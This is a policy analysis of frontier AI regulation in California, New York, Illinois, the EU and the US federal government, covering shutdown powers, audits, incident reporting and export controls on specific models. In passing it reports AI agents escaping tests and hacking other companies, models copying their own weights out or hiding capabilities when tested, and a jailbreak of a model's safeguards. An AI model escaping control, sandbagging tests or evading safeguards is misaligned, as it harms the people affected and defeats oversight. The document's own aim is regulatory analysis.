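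Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further changes, several of which would amend SB 53. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

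In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that required annual audits and the ability to shut models down. His new plan is stricter in some respects, since that bill left the shutdown itself to the developer. Applying baseline standards to every developer would also cover models below SB 53's compute threshold. The drawback is that it would cover small companies too, unless the legislature varies the duties by risk.

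A shutdown order would work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers. If testers found that a chatbot gives real help with making a nerve agent, and the company disputed the finding and kept selling access, officials could cut off that access within hours. The order would do much less about an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. It also depends on officials knowing about the danger, and an attack could be over before a 48-hour report arrives.

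The cap on self-improvement needs a better definition. The governor's office describes the danger as a model that can design its successor "without human input". A company could avoid a rule worded that way by having an engineer approve each step, even if AI did nearly all the research. A limit on the computing power used for automated research would be harder to evade, and the state could base that limit on figures reported under the proposed disclosure duty.

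### Objections to outside verification

The case for checking in advance is that "waiting until after the damage is done is a losing strategy", as Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in an interview about California's suit against OpenAI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). It is less certain that auditors can do the checking.

One worry about outside auditors is that the companies they assess pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Bans on shareholdings and job offers do not remove that pressure, because auditors still need the laboratories to give them access the next year. The November report suggests that state officials might assign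 auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. Anthropic has proposed paying for audits with government or pooled funding. Assignment looks like the most direct remedy, because a developer could no longer drop an auditor for being difficult, but Illinois lets developers hire their own.

Industry groups also object that AI auditing is too immature to make compulsory. The Business Software Alliance pointed to a lack of resources, common audit standards and rules for auditors' conduct. This was an odd objection to AB 1405, which was meant to supply some of those rules. The concern is reasonable where the law requires tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that detects a test may hide what it can do. It is a much weaker argument against Illinois's audits, which rely heavily on records and interviews.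 Auditors can use these to find, for example, that a company switched off monitoring of its agents after promising to maintain it, even if the science of AI is immature.

Anthropic argued in 2024 that building a prototype system was the way to learn what testing should involve. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with power to block a release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is more cautious. It calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a better argument against writing test methods into a statute than against having tests. A commission that revises its standards every year can keep up better than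 a legislature, though it would still be slower than the laboratories.

The remaining objection is that each state could write its own rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal statute that overrides state law. So far the three laws hardly fit that description. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) emphasize how similar the New York and California laws are, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. All three laws also let developers satisfy some duties by following equivalent federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability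 into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

The objection would be stronger against a shutdown power. A company can meet the strictest of several reporting deadlines, but it may not be able to switch a model off for California alone, so a California shutdown order might also cut off service to hospitals and businesses in other states. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the plan nationally or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

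New York copied California's mistakes along with its rules, including the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. As a result, a company may not have to report a model's escape to either state if the escape hurts nobody and involves no deception of the developer.

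## The EU's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers than the laws of California, New York or Illinois. A company that offers a highly capable model in the EU must test it for large-scale dangers and reduce those it finds, regardless of what the company has promised. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can fine a company billions of euros and demand that it take a model off the market.

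The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's separate "high-risk" rules, which cover uses such as hiring software, but did not change these dates. However, developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

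### Which models the rules cover

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

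The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. California has no such power, so its law could miss a small model that became dangerous with little computing power by learning from a much larger one, while the EU's could still cover it. The Commission must also update the threshold as technology changes, which it can do without a new Act.

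A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may argue at that point that the model is less capable than the leading ones and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, so the provider gains little by arguing just to delay them.

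Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. But someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^25 operations for a model that took 3 × 10^25 to train. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it has no duties under this part of the Act. The original developer must still consider the risks from its model's use, which could reasonably include this kind of tampering.

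### Four duties in general terms

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page sets out what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use;
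- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the machines it runs on with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

The EU requires companies to act on many of the matters for which California only requires them to describe their approach. But Article 55 contains no numbers, names no test and sets no limit on acceptable risk, so competent lawyers could disagree about what is adequate.

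### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Companies that sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, at least until the EU has formal technical standards. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out a sequence of steps for signatories.

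The signatory first writes a safety framework for the company as a whole. Then it identifies the risks of each model. It must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions.

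A provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Three of the four compulsory risks closely match California's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth, manipulation, is not part of that definition and is the hardest to measure.

Next the signatory analyses each risk. It runs evaluations, works out how the harm could happen and estimates how likely and severe it would be. Outside evaluators must normally take part, but the signatory can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

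The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding.

Suppose two developers find that their models enable 20% of novices to complete a difficult laboratory step. One set its limit at 10% and must add safeguards or withhold its model, while the other set its limit at 50% and can release. Both have followed the procedure. In California the second developer would be legally safe because it kept its promise. In the EU the AI Office could still argue that a 50% limit fails the legal duty to mitigate systemic risk, but it would have to win that argument without a numerical limit in the law.

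Each signatory sends the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of completing it. It also sends a report on each model, with the evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The signatory does not have to wait for a response before releasing the model, so officials may not start reading the report until the day of release. For its most capable models, a signatory sends an updated report at least every six months. The public receives at most summaries of the framework and model reports.

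Incident deadlines depend on the harm:

| Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row is relevant to the escapes of 2026 because an incident in which an agent breaks out and hacks another company could be reportable even if the agent doesn't injure or deceive anyone. It is doubtful that such an incident would be reportable under California's definition.

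### Who signed, and what refusal costs

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta is the best-known company to refuse.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is legal, but Article 55 still binds the company. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by other means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Christoph adds that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

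These burdens seem modest for a company of Meta's size, and they fall partly on the AI Office. Signatories' reports follow the same outline, so officials can compare them, but officials have to work out a company's own method from scratch.

### Powers since August 2026

| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Require documents, test results and other compliance material | At any time, from any provider |
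| Evaluation (Article 92) | Examine the model itself, including source code, with help from independent experts | When the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, risk mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For deliberate or negligent breaches |

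According to Christoph, 3% of turnover would be over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The fixed sum applies instead to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph also describes a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or refusing access to a model, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives 3% as the limit for those failures too.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that companies comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To request safety mitigations, the Commission must first evaluate the model, and the evaluation must raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article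 55, but a fine alone does not make a model safer.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall do not carry that condition. The Act also words them as requests. The Commission cannot carry them out itself and relies on the threat of a fine for ignoring the request. That should be enough for a company that wants to stay in Europe. The threat would be weaker for a developer willing to leave Europe, or for one whose open-weight model people had already downloaded.

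The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests an evaluation or a measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as it settles competition cases.

### The first four months

The powers took effect during a crisis. In the last days of July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before telling the public, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So the companies did report the incidents to the EU, whether or not they used a formal channel.

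The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A Commission spokesman told the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some reports appeared later, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) on 1 September, which may be why people date the requests to September.

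Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said other developers were left out because the office was already in close contact with them.

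These were "simple" requests, the mildest form. A company risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission issues a second request.

Officials' statements were tougher than their actions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether the October reports describe a second round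 of requests or identify who received the August letters. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use) were the same as in August.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or demanded a withdrawal under these rules, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these dialogues fail.

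The power to compel may have had some effect before anyone used it. In the spring, OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which was very good at finding weaknesses in software. Regnier replied that the Commission would ensure it got access after August "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Before August, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The approaching deadline may have contributed to that offer, though Anthropic was also under political pressure.

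### Staff and technical capacity

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández said that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies at the end of July.

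Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 newcomers joined the safety unit, it would have roughly 80 people, half the recommended minimum, and the escapes have already happened. Under the same law that postponed the high-risk rules, the office now also supervises AI products whose maker built the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

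Headcount is a crude measure of the office's capacity, because one person who can design a good test for loss of control may be as useful as ten who can check forms. People with that skill can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. Christoph notes that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than officials. The Scientific Panel and the office's new lead scientific adviser both help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the adviser as Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be the cheapest way to find out what happens inside a laboratory.

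### Models used in-house or kept out of Europe

The agents that hacked other companies in 2026 were still undergoing tests, so it matters whether the Act covers a model before its release.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act separately exempts a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, if the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that models with systemic risk do not qualify for this second exemption. A company that used such a model throughout its Paris office might therefore have to comply even if customers could not buy the model. The company could argue that the work was research, and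 the Act would probably not apply if the office were in San Francisco.

The EU has more oversight of a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe. The developer must notify the Commission once it knows that training will pass the threshold, which can be months before release. Article 55 expressly includes risks from development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so the AI Office can argue that the developer's safety duties cover internal testing.

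A company has no provider's duties under the EU's rules for a model that nobody ever offers in the EU. For example, a Californian company could keep its strongest model in-house and use it to design the next one without taking on those duties, even if a mistake in California could give the model uncontrolled access to a hospital network in Lyon.

Bot Mutiny quotes a Commission official who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent has broken out.

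Scannell seems right that this is a stretch. Placing a model on the market means making it available there, and a hacked company has not been offered the model. But "very clearly" is too strong, because the Act requires notification during training and mentions development among the sources of risk. The answer probably depends on whether the developer sells that model in Europe, or was about to. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

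Even if the Commission wins, its theory gives it authority only after something has escaped and done damage, so it could not inspect beforehand, as biosafety inspectors do at laboratories.

### How strong the rules are in practice

Christoph calls these powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI, and there is a good case for that. The Act obliges companies to reduce the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. None of the three state laws lets officials do that, or demand that a company withdraw a model that is too dangerous.

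Much in the rules depends on words like "adequate", as critics can point out. Vague duties are not always weak, because what counts as "the state of the art" changes with the technology. But enforcing them requires a regulator who can tell a laboratory that its tests are poor and defend that view in court. The shortage of staff therefore matters a great deal in Brussels, where officials have to know what good practice is. In California, a small office can at least compare a company's conduct with its published promise.

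The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests that it will enforce these rules actively but slowly. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. In a year, an AI developer may replace the model under investigation two or three times.

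Politics could slow enforcement further. McNeil reports that recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and that the EU is uneasy about how much it relies on American software. Recalling a model would cut off European businesses that had built services on it, so the threat is least believable for the models Europe uses most. Those are likely to be among the most capable.

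Some evidence already suggests that the rules have not changed companies' behaviour enough. Members of the Scientific Panel met Virkkunen in October and warned that leading laboratories were investing in more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. By then, the Act's safety duties had applied to the companies for over a year, but they had faced possible fines for only two months. The AI Office's first full evaluation of a model will be more informative than another round of letters because it will show whether officials can find a danger that the developer missed or left out.

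## US federal review before release and export controls

Congress has passed no law that lets the federal government approve or block a frontier model. In June 2026, the government nevertheless used export law, which governs what Americans may send to foreigners, to force offline two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to hold it back. Officials call their process for reviewing new models voluntary, but critics say it is a form of licensing that no statute authorizes.

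### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the White House's change of course to that announcement. Until then, the administration had mostly removed rules on AI. In May 2025, for example, the Commerce Department said it would rescind a Biden-era rule that put model weights under export control.

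President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Agencies must harden government computers, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate fixes for software weaknesses. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

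One section deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
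- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the first outside partners get the model, and the order sets no waiting period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a single day would still comply with the order's wording. The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

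### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The letter also threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which draws on a Bloomberg report.

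Lutnick acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had seen only a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known flaws.

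According to Anthropic's later report, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic also tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with another model.

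The government's worry was still understandable. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a broad enough bypass would have given everyone the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Testers had not found such a bypass, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, letting approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

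Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The White House calls such cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated while its best models required a licence.

### How an export rule ended access at home

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the relevant export rules. It usually publishes lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic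 "Export Controls Directive"*.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers, for example, a Canadian programmer in Seattle on a temporary work visa.

The directive did not prohibit Americans from using Fable, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. A developer that already checked passports might have kept its American customers. Rozenshtein points out that it would still have had to lock out its own foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

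Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had some reason to fear that those services would want Mythos. But the military intelligence rule is an odd basis for stopping ordinary civilians in countries such as Denmark from using Fable, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying either ground to every foreign person.

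A more basic difficulty is whether using a model online is an export at all. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

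Commerce has two possible replies:

- **Distillation.** A foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that people can also reverse-engineer source code from ordinary compiled software, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, and a user plainly does receive the instructions.

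The argument based on dangerous answers seems stronger, but it would justify controlling particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled two whole models. To justify a blanket ban this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

No court ruled on the directive, so Commerce can try the same approach again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In the letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed,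 and to change the list of approved users "at any time".

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had spent a month previewing the model to officials and expected a staggered release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer.

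About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI said at the time that Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

The wait lasted under two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

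The official was right that OpenAI could legally have refused under the executive order. But OpenAI had just watched the government act against Anthropic, which the administration said had refused a request. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls work as an implicit threat to every later developer. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the quickest way to a broad release. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that expects trouble if it refuses will also find cooperation quicker.

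### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework in early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations. It showed the text only to participating companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they had blacked out nearly everything of interest. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right had asked in a letter for the document to be published. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents,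 despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them and criminals could learn which weaknesses it cares about. But the White House could publish its deadlines, its criteria for choosing trusted partners and any procedure for contesting a decision without revealing the tests.

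Secrecy also favours companies that are already large. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that was left out cannot tell whether its next model would be covered or how long to allow for a review.

The voluntary review and the export letter are legally separate, and they give very different answers to the five questions:

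| Question | Voluntary review | Export control letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody in law; developers choose to take part | The company that receives the letter |
| What triggers it | A model's hacking ability passes a secret threshold | Commerce decides that exports pose a national security risk |
| When it acts | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Immediately, even after public release |
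| What the authority can do | Test the model and help choose early users | Forbid foreign access without a licence |
| Who checks | Government testers, using a classified benchmark | Commerce; a court only if someone sues |

The export bureau does not need other agencies' agreement to issue an export letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

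### Only hacking is certain to be tested

Hacking is the only danger from AI that the order mentions. Its benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model becomes "covered" only through that benchmark. The full framework might go further, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished version as a test of hacking too. The AI Now Institute reports that, based on leaks, the framework omits many core AI safety concerns.

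**Biological weapons.** The order would not cover a model just because it could help someone grow a dangerous virus. A developer could release a specialised biology model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking without being invited to a federal review. The largest models tend to be good at both, so testers who have a model because of its hacking skills might also examine its biology skills. CAISI tests models for safety more broadly under separate agreements, and Anthropic has promised early access for any model that advances abilities "relevant to national security". But the order gives CAISI no role, as Axios noted.

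**Loss of control.** A high score on the cyber benchmark could help identify models that need stronger containment, since the agents that escaped in 2026 needed hacking skills to reach other companies. But the benchmark measures only capability, and a model that hacks only on request is far less worrying than an equally skilled one that sometimes hacks unprompted. Nothing public suggests that the review tests for unprompted hacking.

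The framework could in theory reach a model that is still in the laboratory, because a developer can ask officials to look at a model under development. But the early access period is counted back from a planned release to partners. If a company intends to keep its best model for its own research, there is no release date, and the framework sets no other point at which the government should see the model.

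Even for hacking, it is unclear how much testing by others would supplement the government's own. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism. The concern is still a practical one, because British government testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before its release, and the June directive, read literally, would have required a licence for them to continue.

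### Open-weight models from abroad

Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that reproduced the demonstration in the Amazon report, stayed available while Fable was offline. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has released the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download. The US government cannot order Moonshot to withdraw those weights from computers around the world.

Export law is especially unsuited to this problem because it controls what leaves the United States, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. The US government has powers over imports of technology from foreign adversaries, and it could perhaps use them to stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model. That would barely hinder a criminal who has a copy and rents computers elsewhere.

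The voluntary review does not fill the gap. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that is accurate, the framework leaves out American open-weight models too. These models most need review before release because nobody can recall them afterward. A foreign developer could volunteer, but a Chinese laboratory seems very unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

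The usual reply is that the strongest open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, so reviewing the closed ones still gives defenders time. This is fair, because defenders who get a powerful hacking model some months before criminals can download an equivalent can use it to find and repair weaknesses. The argument best supports the executive order's early access for hospitals, banks and utilities. It gives less support to a ban on foreign access, which also denies the head start to defenders in allied countries.

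Export controls can even widen the gap. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other countries' technology even when it is inferior. A European bank that lost Fable without warning has a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls will not stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the US government could regulate it better at home without harming competition.

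### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Export law makes some allowance for this by exempting software that its owner has already distributed widely. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exemption seems to suit open-weight models better, because people who download one receive a copy, while Fable's users receive only answers.

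The closest precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing of encryption source code as a restraint on speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, though export controls on code survived. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* therefore concludes that controlling software is not in itself new. The new step is applying rules for discrete transfers to a service that anyone can use at any time.

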